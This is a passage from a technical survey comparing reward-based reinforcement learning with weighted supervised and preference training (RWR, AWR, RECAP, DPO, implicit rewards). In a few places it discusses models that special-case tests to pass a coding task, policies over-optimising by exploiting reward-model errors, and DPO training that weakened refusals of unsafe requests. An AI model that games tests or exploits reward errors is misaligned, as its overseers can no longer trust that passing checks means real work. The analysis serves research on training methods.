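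Even a rule with fixed weights can produce updates that are not the gradient of any function. Suppose a two-token response is correct only if both tokens are "up", with probabilities p and q, and a rule multiplies the first token's advantage by 0.5 and the second's by 1.5. The total weight is unchanged, as in Li and colleagues' method. The updates to the two logits are 0.5p(1 − p)q and 1.5pq(1 − q). Their cross-derivatives differ by a factor of three, but would be equal if the updates were a gradient. The success rate still rises here because each token has its own logit. In a language model, the tokens share parameters, so the rule can move a parameter the wrong way. If the first token's update to a shared parameter is +2 and the second's is −1, the total is +1 without the rule and −0.5 with it.

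Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave to future work the search for objectives that token-level rules maximise. Any such objective would have to depend on more than the success rate, because two equally accurate policies can differ in which tokens determine their answers.

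## How do reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression turn rewards into label weights?

Rules that edit the advantages of single tokens have no known objective, partly because their weights change whenever the policy changes. An older family of methods works in rounds. Each round turns rewards into positive label weights and holds them fixed while a supervised learner fits the weighted data. Within a round, we know the target policy exactly, so we can convert label weights into rewards and back.

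### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression (RWR) for robot control in 2007, building on work by Dayan and Hinton from 1997. The learner samples actions from its current policy, weights each one by the return that followed, and fits a new policy by maximum likelihood. In each state, the new policy maximises

Σ π_old(a|s) Q(s, a) log π(a|s)

A weighted log-likelihood is highest when the policy's probabilities match the proportions in the weighted data. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, therefore write the result of one round as

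π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action with twice the average return doubles in probability.

The first gradient step of the fit is the REINFORCE update, but RWR keeps training on the same weighted samples until the fit is complete. With rewards of 0 and 1, RWR is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the successful samples, and if there is only one state, one round reaches the final policy.

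In a single state, one round changes the expected return from V to E[Q²]/V, a gain of Var(Q)/V. A variance cannot be negative, so no round makes the policy worse. Štrupl and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps and prove that RWR converges to a globally optimal policy. Their proof assumes that every reward is positive and that the starting policy gives every action some probability. It also assumes exact values of Q and V and the ability to represent any policy, which rules out neural networks.

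Adding a constant to make rewards positive can slow learning, because a larger constant makes the weights more nearly equal. Suppose the actions in the three-action example earn 1, 0 and −1. Adding 2 to every reward makes them all positive, and one round moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.65, 0.26, 0.09). Adding 11 instead moves it only to about (0.53, 0.29, 0.18). The choice of constant would not change an expected policy gradient, but here the larger one cuts the first round's gain in expected reward from 0.27 to 0.05.

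Exponentiating the rewards also makes them positive, and it turns an added constant into a common factor that normalisation removes. Peters and Schaal had claimed that a broad class of increasing transformations leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1, while the second gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. Replacing each reward r with 3ʳ changes the averages to 3 for the first action and (9 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 3.67 for the second, so the second action becomes optimal.

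### Where the exponential comes from

In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derive exponential weights by limiting how far a new policy π may move from μ, the policy that produced the data. The policy μ may be a mixture of older policies. The improvement of π over μ is the average advantage A(s, a), measured under μ, over the states π visits and the actions it takes. This average is hard to optimise because those states depend on π, so Peng and colleagues use the states in the data instead. This approximation is good only while π stays close to μ, so they cap the KL divergence between the two.

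In one state, with β as the price of divergence, the problem is to maximise

Σ π(a) A(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative must be the same for every action:

A(a) − β log(π(a)/μ(a)) − β = constant

Solving for π gives

π*(a) = μ(a) exp(A(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The last step trains a network to match π* by minimising KL(π*‖π). Apart from a term that training cannot change, this means maximising Σ π*(a) log π(a). Since π* is μ multiplied by a known factor, samples from the data are enough to estimate the sum, and the learner maximises the average over the data of

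exp(A(s, a)/β) log π(a|s)

This is SFT with a label weight of exp(A/β), which Peng and colleagues call advantage-weighted regression (AWR). They keep β constant and cap the weights because an occasional very large weight can destabilise training.

The table gives final returns on three simulated walking and running tasks, with SAC, a strong conventional algorithm, for comparison.

| Task | RWR | AWR | SAC |
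|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 9,297 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 5,813 | 5,805 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 8,048 |

Peng and colleagues found that the most important components of AWR were reusing older data and subtracting V(s) before taking the exponential. The subtraction changes how much weight each state gets relative to other states, but not the relative weights of actions within a state, where the factor exp(−V/β) cancels. With β = 1 and no subtraction, a state with a value of 5 gets about 148 times the weight of a state with a value of 0, and a network with shared parameters will fit the first at the expense of the second.

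### A dictionary between weights and rewards

Now suppose that a developer sets the weights by hand. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* proves that training with fixed weights w leads to token probabilities proportional to μ(a)w(a). A reward r with a divergence price of β leads to probabilities proportional to μ(a)exp(r(a)/β). The two policies are the same if

r(a) = β log w(a) + a constant for each state

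| Label edit | Equivalent change in the action's reward |
|---|---|
| Put k copies of each example in the data | +β log k |
| Keep one example in ten | −2.3β |
| Delete every example of the action | −∞ |
| Multiply all the weights in a state by the same number | None that matters |
| Give the action a negative weight | No equivalent |

The match is between optima, and the two kinds of training can still take different routes to them.

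Suppose three actions have data probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with β = 1. The average reward is 0.3, so the advantages are 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. The table shows the weights and the resulting policy before and after the developer raises the second action's reward by 1.

| Action | Weight | New probability | Weight after the edit | New probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
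| First | 2.01 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.74 | 0.17 | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The reward edit changes all three weights because it raises the average reward to 0.6. A label edit can reach the same policy by multiplying only the second action's original weight by e ≈ 2.72, which gives weights of 2.01, 2.01 and 0.27. Each is 1.35 times the corresponding weight in the fourth column, and this common factor does not affect the target.

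Ordinary SFT gives every example a weight of 1, which corresponds to a constant reward, so here only the penalty for leaving the data shapes the policy. When we compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, the same training corresponded to a reward of 1/π. The implicit reward therefore depends on which reinforcement learning problem we compare SFT with. It also depends on β, which we can't determine from the weights. A weight of 2 could correspond to a reward of 0.69 at β = 1 or 0.069 at β = 0.1.

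A developer who starts from rewards has to choose β, and that choice can matter more than the reward edit. Suppose the developer subtracts 1 from the reward of programs that special-case the tests. Their weight relative to other programs then falls to 90% of its previous value if β is 10, to 37% if β is 1, and to 1/22,000 if β is 0.1, which is almost the same as deleting them.

### Where the dictionary fails

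A reward can only reweight actions that are in the data. If μ(a) is zero, μ(a)exp(r/β) is zero for any finite reward. If every recorded solution to the prime-number task special-cases the tests, a penalty for special-casing lowers all their weights by the same factor, so the target does not change. Peng and colleagues consider this restriction an advantage when the learner cannot collect new data, because methods that estimate the value of untried actions often overestimate it.

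A reward of zero everywhere makes every advantage zero and every weight 1, so AWR becomes plain imitation. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested how much this hurts performance on standard datasets by replacing the true rewards with their average or with zero.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
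| HalfCheetah, medium-quality data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Maze, journeys to random places | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

The reward hardly affected scores on the HalfCheetah data, so a good score there is no evidence that AWR learned anything from the reward. The reward mattered a great deal in the maze, where most recorded journeys were headed somewhere other than the goal. The Hopper row shows that even a constant reward can favor some actions over others. A Hopper episode ends when the simulated robot falls over, so with a constant positive reward, the robot collects more by staying upright longer. That probably explains why setting every reward to the average scored higher than setting every reward to zero on all five Hopper datasets.

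The dictionary also assumes that the network can reach the target in every state. Suppose two equally common prompts look identical to a model, and the weighted data give a certain answer a target probability of 90% on one prompt and 10% on the other. The best single probability for both prompts is 50%. If the developer triples every weight on the second prompt, it falls to (0.9 + 3 × 0.1)/4 = 30%. The dictionary equates that change with adding the same reward to every answer on the second prompt, which would leave the reinforcement learner's policy unchanged.

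Wen and colleagues' OSW-FT depends on this gap. It uses one reference answer per problem, so positive weights cannot change the target. They can only change which problems the shared parameters fit first and how well they fit each one.

In tasks with several steps, one round of AWR can also make a good early action less likely, because it measures advantages under the old policy. In the earlier two-state task, stopping early earns 0.7 and going "up" twice earns 1, but "up" in s₁ starts with an advantage of −0.1. With β = 0.25, the first round raises the probability of "up" in s₂ to 98% but lowers it in s₁ to 31%. A second round, with new data and new advantages, raises the probability in s₁ to 58%. Weighting whole runs by the exponential of their total reward would have given 63% in the first round, because both choices in a run that goes up twice get that run's weight.

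Weighting whole runs gives a lucky run a large weight even if the decisions in it were poor, as in Štrupl and colleagues' gamble. AWR has the same problem when it estimates an advantage from a single observed return, because the average of the exponentials is larger than the exponential of the average. In their example, the weights favour the gamble whenever β is below about 1.44.

### Asking for a high return

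Another group of methods leaves the weights at 1 and puts the outcome into the model's input. The learner records what each stretch of behaviour achieved, trains on "in this situation, to achieve this outcome, take this action", and at test time asks for the outcome it wants. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model that receives a request for outcome g chooses actions with probability

π(a|s, g) = μ(a|s) P(g|s, a) / P(g|s)

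This is the RWR update for a reward of 1 when the outcome is g and 0 otherwise, because P(g|s, a) is then Q and P(g|s) is V. Adding the outcome as an input therefore has the same effect as weighting the label.

This training is equivalent to rewarding the model for hitting the requested outcome, rather than for a high average return. In the gamble example, a model asked for a return of 2 always gambles, because no other action ever produced a 2, and it earns 0.67 on average instead of 1. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated training of this kind finds optimal policies when the environment is deterministic and, under further conditions, comes close when it is nearly deterministic. In other environments, a tiny change to the environment can cause a sudden jump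 in how often the learner reaches its goals. The proofs cover finite environments without neural networks. Plain text generation is deterministic in this sense, but tool calls and conversations with people need not be.

### Robots that learn from labelled advantages

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use a similar method, RECAP, to train robots that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before the task succeeds, and its predictions give an estimated advantage for each recorded action. During training, the model's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the estimate exceeds a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. In use, the input always includes the positive label.

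Amin and colleagues chose this method over AWR because AWR discards or heavily downweights much of the data, making it a kind of filtered imitation. In the ideal case, though, their method is also filtered imitation, because a model that perfectly learned what to do after "Advantage: positive" would reproduce the actions with that label, as if the developers had deleted the rest. Any benefit must come from how a real network learns. For example, it may still learn about cloth and cardboard from the negative examples. Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the second network predicts, which is a direct edit to the labels.

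Adding data from the robots' own attempts more than doubled successes per hour on diverse laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. Another test targeted one mistake, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues also trained AWR and PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, on the data from their final T-shirts-and-shorts run. Both fell well short of RECAP in successes per hour, though AWR's policy was reasonably reliable but much slower. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting rule, because the AWR model started from a version without RECAP's pre-training on advantages.

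Neither weights nor labels can supply actions missing from the data, so the choice of data matters as much as the rule for weighting or labeling it. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deliberately puts a robot into bad situations, such as slips and displaced objects, and records recoveries, which ordinary attempts rarely contain. The paper compares its method with an open-source reproduction of RECAP's advantage-conditioned training, but the two datasets covered different situations, and it concludes that neither method dominates.

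### Weighted training for language models

In language models, the exponential form suits groups of sampled responses. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) trains small models on several responses per prompt and divides a total weight of 1 among them in proportion to exp(A/τ), where τ corresponds to β. If two responses have an advantage of +1 and two of −1, then at τ = 1 the better ones get 0.44 each and the worse ones 0.06 each. The model is still trained to imitate the worse responses, so the method needs a separate penalty to make wrong answers less likely. When all the responses are equally good, the model imitates them with equal weight, whereas under GRPO it would learn nothing from that prompt. *wd1* (2025) applies exponential advantage weights to diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of a text in parallel. Direct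 preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons between responses, starts from the same exponential form.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the reward-weighted framework to explain and fix a problem with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which weights each token by the model's current probability of it. When training raises a token's probability, it also raises that token's weight in the next round. With the earlier 60/40 split between two tokens, a model that starts at 50/50 and fits the weighted data completely in each round reaches 98/2 after ten rounds. The fixed method, ASFT, adds a penalty of λKL(π_base‖π) for drifting from the original model, with λ = 0.05.

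This divergence runs in the opposite direction to AWR's. Reducing KL(π_base‖π) is the same as supervised training on the original model's next-token probabilities, so the penalty edits the labels by adding those probabilities with a small weight. In the three-action example, if the demonstration is always the third action, DFT alone would push that action's probability to 1, but with the penalty it settles at about 0.96.

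The table gives average accuracy in per cent for LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| Training data | Before training | SFT | SFT with anchor | DFT | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 10,000 examples | 31.38 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Mathematics, 30,000 examples | 12.61 | 19.93 | 18.60 | 27.66 | 27.18 |
| Mathematics, 100,000 examples | 12.61 | 19.15 | 19.22 | 26.04 | 30.50 |

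In the medical results, the anchor and DFT's weights each did worse than plain SFT alone, but together they beat it by almost 9 points. Preventing drift explains why ASFT recovers DFT's losses, but not why it beats SFT by so much. In mathematics, the anchor helped at one data size but not at the other. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* later found little difference between the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where ASFT scored 36.49 and DFT scored 35.93.

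*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* proposes fixing the weights before training starts. A frozen copy of the original model sees the correct final answer, and its probability for each token in the worked solution becomes that token's weight. By Bayes' rule, the weight is the model's ordinary probability for the token multiplied by

P(answer | text including the token) / P(answer | text before it)

In the dictionary, the logarithm of this ratio corresponds to a reward for making the right answer more likely. A token that doubles the model's chance of reaching that answer gets a reward of β log 2.

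PriFT, a 2026 method, weights tokens by the frozen model's ordinary probabilities and leaves out the ratio, so comparing the two methods isolates the ratio's effect. On five mathematics tests, the ratio raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 38.68 to 42.73 but lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's from 48.63 to 47.80. Freezing the weights helped more clearly, though the paper tested this on only one model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 32.94 with frozen weights and 29.82 with weights recomputed from the current model during training.

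## What reward do preference labels imply in direct preference optimisation?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) computes a reward from the policy, reversing the formula that advantage-weighted regression uses to compute the policy to imitate from a reward. Training on people's choices between responses therefore fits a reward and a policy at once. If people compare each pair many times and the model can represent the result, editing their labels is exactly equivalent to editing the reward, though real training runs rarely meet both conditions.

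### From a reward to a loss on comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference model π_ref. The reference is normally the model after SFT. The best policy has the familiar exponential form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

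Computing the normalising factor Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt x, which is far too expensive for a language model. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

and the awkward last term depends only on the prompt.

The labels enter through the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a score and that people prefer A to B with probability

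P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.10 gives 75%. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. DPO can then put the model in training, π, in place of π* and minimise

−log σ(β log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)))

where y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's *implicit reward*.

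The gradient of this loss is a supervised update with two label weights, +w on the preferred response and −w on the rejected one, where w is β times the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong ranking. At the start, w is β/2, because a model identical to its reference has an implicit reward of zero everywhere. It shrinks as the model learns the ranking. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this changing weight could cause the model to degenerate, which fits the earlier warning about constant negative weights on a fixed dataset.

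### Flipping 25 labels

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 75 prefer A. The loss is lowest when the model predicts 75%, so the implied reward gap is log(75/25) = log 3, or about 1.10. At that gap, each of the 75 labels for A has a weight of 0.25β and each of the 25 labels for B has a weight of 0.75β, so their updates cancel. If a developer flips 25 of the labels for A, the count becomes 50 to 50 and the gap falls to zero, which is the same as lowering A's reward by 1.10 relative to B's.

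The effect on the policy depends on β, because the optimal odds of A against B, relative to the reference, are exp(gap/β). The 25 flips reduce these odds to 1, from 3 when β = 1 and from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 when β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the first flip alone reduces them to about 34,900.

In DPO, the labels determine the reward and β determines the odds, whereas in weighted SFT the labels determined the target odds and β affected only the size of the equivalent reward. Duplicating all 100 comparisons does not change the DPO optimum, because 150 wins out of 200 imply the same reward gap as 75 out of 100.

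A third response can make the labels impossible to fit. Suppose 75% of people also prefer B to C. The two gaps add up to log 9, so under the Bradley–Terry model 90% of people must prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no reward fits all three results, even though the majorities agree on the order A, B, C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a reward can fit the labels only if the log-odds around every such triangle add up to zero. Here they add up to log 3. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting reward predicts 68% for each neighbouring pair and 82% for A against C, and a larger model would not fit any better. Flipping labels between A and C would then also change the implied gap between A and B.

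### Is every policy optimal for some reward?

The derivation also works for policies that DPO did not train. For any policy π that gives every response a positive probability, we can define the reward as β log(π/π_ref). The formula for the best policy then gives π_ref × (π/π_ref), which is π itself. Every such policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also states, and any change of policy can be described as a change of reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Among rewards that differ only by such a function, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref).

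Every model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so this optimality is no evidence that a model pursues anything. If someone added random noise to a model's parameters, the damaged model would be optimal for a new implicit reward. The implicit reward also depends on the reference model, and it is zero when a model is compared with itself.

The implicit reward is informative if it predicts something it wasn't fitted to, such as which of two new responses people would prefer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same comparisons with the same loss. In one experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and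 the rejected ones disagreed, while another used general chat data. The table gives the share of pairs each kind ranked correctly.

| Test | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, original wording | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement, paraphrased, new prompts | 0.019 | 1 |
| Chat, same kind of data | 0.646 | 0.752 |
| Chat, paraphrased or translated | 0.602 | 0.665 |
| Mathematics and code, after chat training | 0.720 | 0.621 |

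Guessing would score 0.5, so the implicit reward ranked paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement almost every time. It had learned to favour particular words rather than agreement. According to Razin and colleagues, this happens because making one wording more likely can make a synonym less likely in the same position. An explicit model, by contrast, tends to give similar scores to responses with similar representations. The implicit reward did better than the explicit one on the unfamiliar subjects, so it isn't simply a noisier copy.

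An implicit reward can also contain information that doesn't appear in the model's behaviour. In the same paper, a billion-parameter model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of new cases, but the model could not produce any valid routes. A response with a probability of one in a billion can become 59,049 times more likely and still almost never appear.

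Over-optimisation is another reason to take the implicit reward seriously. In RLHF, the true quality of responses rises and then falls as the policy moves further from the reference, because the policy exploits errors in the reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a finding that DPO follows the same pattern, sometimes within the first pass through the data, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

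### A reward for every token

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation works at the response level, and *From r to Q* repeats it at the token level. The paper interprets the model's logits as optimal Q-values for a problem that includes the penalty for drifting from the reference. The policy and the value of a state are then

π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β), with V*(s) = β log Σ exp(Q*(s, a)/β)

Text generation is deterministic, so the reward follows from the Q-values and the value of the next state s′:

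r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − β log π_ref(a|s) − V*(s′)

The paper proves that this is a one-to-one correspondence, with exactly one optimal Q-function for each reward and one reward for each Q-function. Combining the equations gives the implicit reward of a token:

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

This is the original reward with potential-based shaping, and it equals the token's optimal advantage once the drift penalty is included. When summed over a whole response, the shaping terms cancel except for the prompt's value, which both responses share.

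In the earlier two-state task, only going up twice earns a reward of 1. With a 50/50 reference policy and β = 1, the values of s₁ and s₂ are 0.36 and 0.62.

| State and action | Original reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| s₁, up | 0 | +0.26 |
| s₁, down | 0 | −0.36 |
| s₂, up | 1 | +0.38 |
| s₂, down | 0 | −0.62 |

The total implicit reward is 0.64 for going up twice and −0.36 for either way of failing. The difference is 1, as it was under the original reward, so comparisons between complete runs cannot distinguish the two rewards. However, the first step receives more of the credit under the implicit reward.

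The policy determines its per-token reward only up to shaping, because adding the same number to every logit in a state changes the Q-values but not the policy. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a model trained on whole-response labels will give credit to the right tokens. The paper's direct evidence that it does is a few examples. In one, its authors edited a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing a $38,000 salary to $250,000 and an entry-level job to a management one. The model's implicit reward changed for the altered words but barely changed for the rest.

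The token-level theory also predicts that searching for the most probable text under a DPO model is the same as searching for high reward with a drift penalty. Keeping five candidate texts during generation raised the win rate of the model's summaries by 10–15%. Wider searches produced very long answers and lower win rates, as expected from over-optimising an imperfect reward.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, extend the argument to SFT. From the objective of matching an expert's behaviour while keeping the model close to its starting point, they derive the SFT loss as a special case of learning an implicit reward. This adds another candidate to the rewards already proposed for SFT, such as 1/π and a constant. The derivation has a gap because it measures the mismatch with the expert by total variation distance, using a formula that holds only for rewards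 within a fixed range, while log-ratios are unbounded.

Wang and colleagues also observe that the reference model drops out of the SFT gradient, so nothing in the loss limits how far the model drifts from it. They therefore lowered the learning rate during SFT, and the win rate on an instruction-following test after DPO training rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. The result is useful, but it is weak evidence for the theory because a lower learning rate could help for many reasons.

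### Preferences that look certain

Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. A single label implies infinite log-odds, so no finite reward gap between the two responses fits it, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever the value of β. Flipping that label changes the target from plus infinity to minus infinity. In practice, shared parameters and a limited number of training steps keep the gap finite, but its size then depends on when training stopped as well as on the labels. A separate reward model has the same problem during fitting, but once it has finite scores, the drift penalty limits how far the policy can move in response to them.

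*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the best RLHF policy gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They found that 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset broke this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The reward added only 0.20 on average to the log-odds of the preferred response, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69.

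The condition is stricter than the algebra requires. Suppose the reference favours B over A by a million to one. If 75 of the 100 labels favour A and β = 0.1, the best RLHF policy multiplies A's odds by 59,049, so it still favours B by about 17 to 1. DPO trained on all 100 labels has the same optimum. The two methods differ when each pair has a single label, because DPO then keeps raising A's odds without limit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whichever response the policy favours. By their figure, even a perfect RLHF policy would rank the rejected response higher 45.5% of the time, which is a problem for developers but doesn't break the equivalence.

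The paper's method, CPO, requires a larger gap between the two responses, especially when the reference model gives either of them a low probability. When the researchers deliberately degraded the reference model by training it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.60%, compared with 17.23% for DPO. CPO achieves this by changing the objective, so its best policy is no longer the one defined by the original reward and drift penalty.

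### Responses that nobody compared

The labels constrain only the responses that people compared. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C a probability of one third each, β is 1, and the data contain only comparisons of A and B, in which people preferred A 75% of the time. Any policy that makes A three times as likely as B has the lowest possible loss. One such policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another gives them 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96. Both fit the labels equally well, but the implicit reward of C is −0.51 under the first and +1.06 under the second.

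Razin, Malladi and colleagues show in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that training can produce something like the second policy. They trained models on single prompts with one-word answers and recorded the largest fall in the preferred word's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
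| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |

The first case is harmless because the probability went to answers with the same meaning. In the others, some of it went to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues explain this using the vectors a network uses to represent output words. The update follows the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never", so whatever the words share, such as negation, can cancel out. What remains may match "Yes" better than "No".

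The same effect undermined safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar internal representations prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

The probability of preferred responses can also fall when training is working as intended. *From r to Q* points out that the average implicit reward over the reference model's responses equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. For example, if a 50/50 reference becomes 75/25, the average log-ratio is −0.14. Developers often make the reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and if it has learned their distribution, their average log-probability has to fall during DPO. It would also be lower at the exact RLHF optimum. To tell whether something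 has gone wrong, a developer has to check which responses gained the probability that the preferred ones lost.

### Models that cannot represent the optimum

The derivation assumes that the model can give any probability to any response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that when it can't, DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the model can express. Which reward is closest depends on how many times the dataset compares each pair of responses.

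Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with a single parameter θ. The model's probabilities for the three responses are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so raising the probability of the second response always lowers that of the first. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the labels correctly favour the first, and DPO raises θ. With β = 10, θ settles at about 0.1. The probability of the best response then falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward falls to 0.97. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and second responses instead, θ settles at about −0.05, close to the RLHF optimum, and the average reward rises to 1.02. Both datasets follow the same true reward and can contain unlimited labels. Changing only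 how often each pair appears reverses the direction of training, though it would not affect the optimum of a model that could represent any policy.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number that can account for the part of the reward the model cannot represent. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The untrained model scored 25.37%.

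| Training comparisons | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| From other MMLU-Pro questions | 46.60 | 51.95 |
| From a general chat dataset | 27.06 | 39.26 |

These gains are large, particularly in the second row, but they don't show that limited capacity held DPO back. Gopalan and colleagues note that a language model typically has far more parameters than its dataset has comparisons, so it may be able to fit every training label without the extra numbers.

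## Why do the two routes give different results in practice?

Reward training and label training can share an update, an objective or an optimum, yet the resulting models often differ in how well they perform the new task, how much they forget and how they handle unfamiliar problems. Most of the measured differences come from the data, and developers can reduce them without changing the loss. Others arise because some algorithms do more with a reward than multiply gradients by it.

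### Credit that passes between runs

Suppose a learner has three recorded runs through five states:

- s₂ → s₃, with a reward of 10
- s₁ → s₄, with a reward of 5
- s₁ → s₂ → s₅, with a reward of 0

A method that weights each action by the return of the run it came from gives the move from s₁ to s₄ a weight of 5 and the move from s₁ to s₂ a weight of 0. A policy fitted to this weighted data always goes from s₁ to s₄ and earns 5. It has also learned to go from s₂ to s₃, but it never reaches s₂.

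Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for each action and moves it towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With γ = 1, moving from s₂ to s₃ is worth 10, so moving from s₁ to s₂ is worth 0 + 10 = 10, compared with 5 for moving to s₄. The learner therefore takes the route s₁ → s₂ → s₃, which appears in none of the runs. It could not have done so if no run had gone from s₁ to s₂, because it would know nothing about that move.

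The maximum in the formula matters because the average return from s₂ in the data is (10 + 0)/2 = 5, which makes s₂ and s₄ look equally good. An actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of its value, could break the tie by first learning to choose s₃ in s₂ and then re-estimating the value of s₂ from the same three runs. REINFORCE would need a new run that goes from s₁ to s₂ after learning to choose s₃.

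The equivalence between rewards and label weights is therefore specific to policy gradients, where every update is a weighted sum of ∇log π(a|s). Actor-critic updates also have this form, with weights that come from the value estimate. Q-learning updates value estimates directly, without a ∇log π(a|s) term. A developer could write labels that lead to the same final policy, but only after working out that s₂ is worth 10.

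This advantage may not matter at scale, because it relies on looking one step ahead from a state that two runs share, and in complicated environments exactly the same state rarely recurs. Text is an extreme case. The state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. If every recorded response starts from the prompt, the recorded steps form a tree, and every complete path through the tree is one of the recorded responses. Q-learning could find the best of them but not assemble a new one. A neural network may treat similar texts as similar states, so a learned value function could still use the outcome of one response to value steps in another. How well that works depends on how the network generalises, and we can't judge that from the three-run example.

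### Behaviour that nobody has labelled

A reward function can score new responses, while a fixed set of labels covers only the responses in it. Suppose the model starts to write correct programs that take an hour to run late in its training on the prime-number task. Tests with a time limit fail these programs as soon as they appear. The old labels include no such programs, so they can affect the model's chance of writing them only indirectly, through parameters that also affect other programs.

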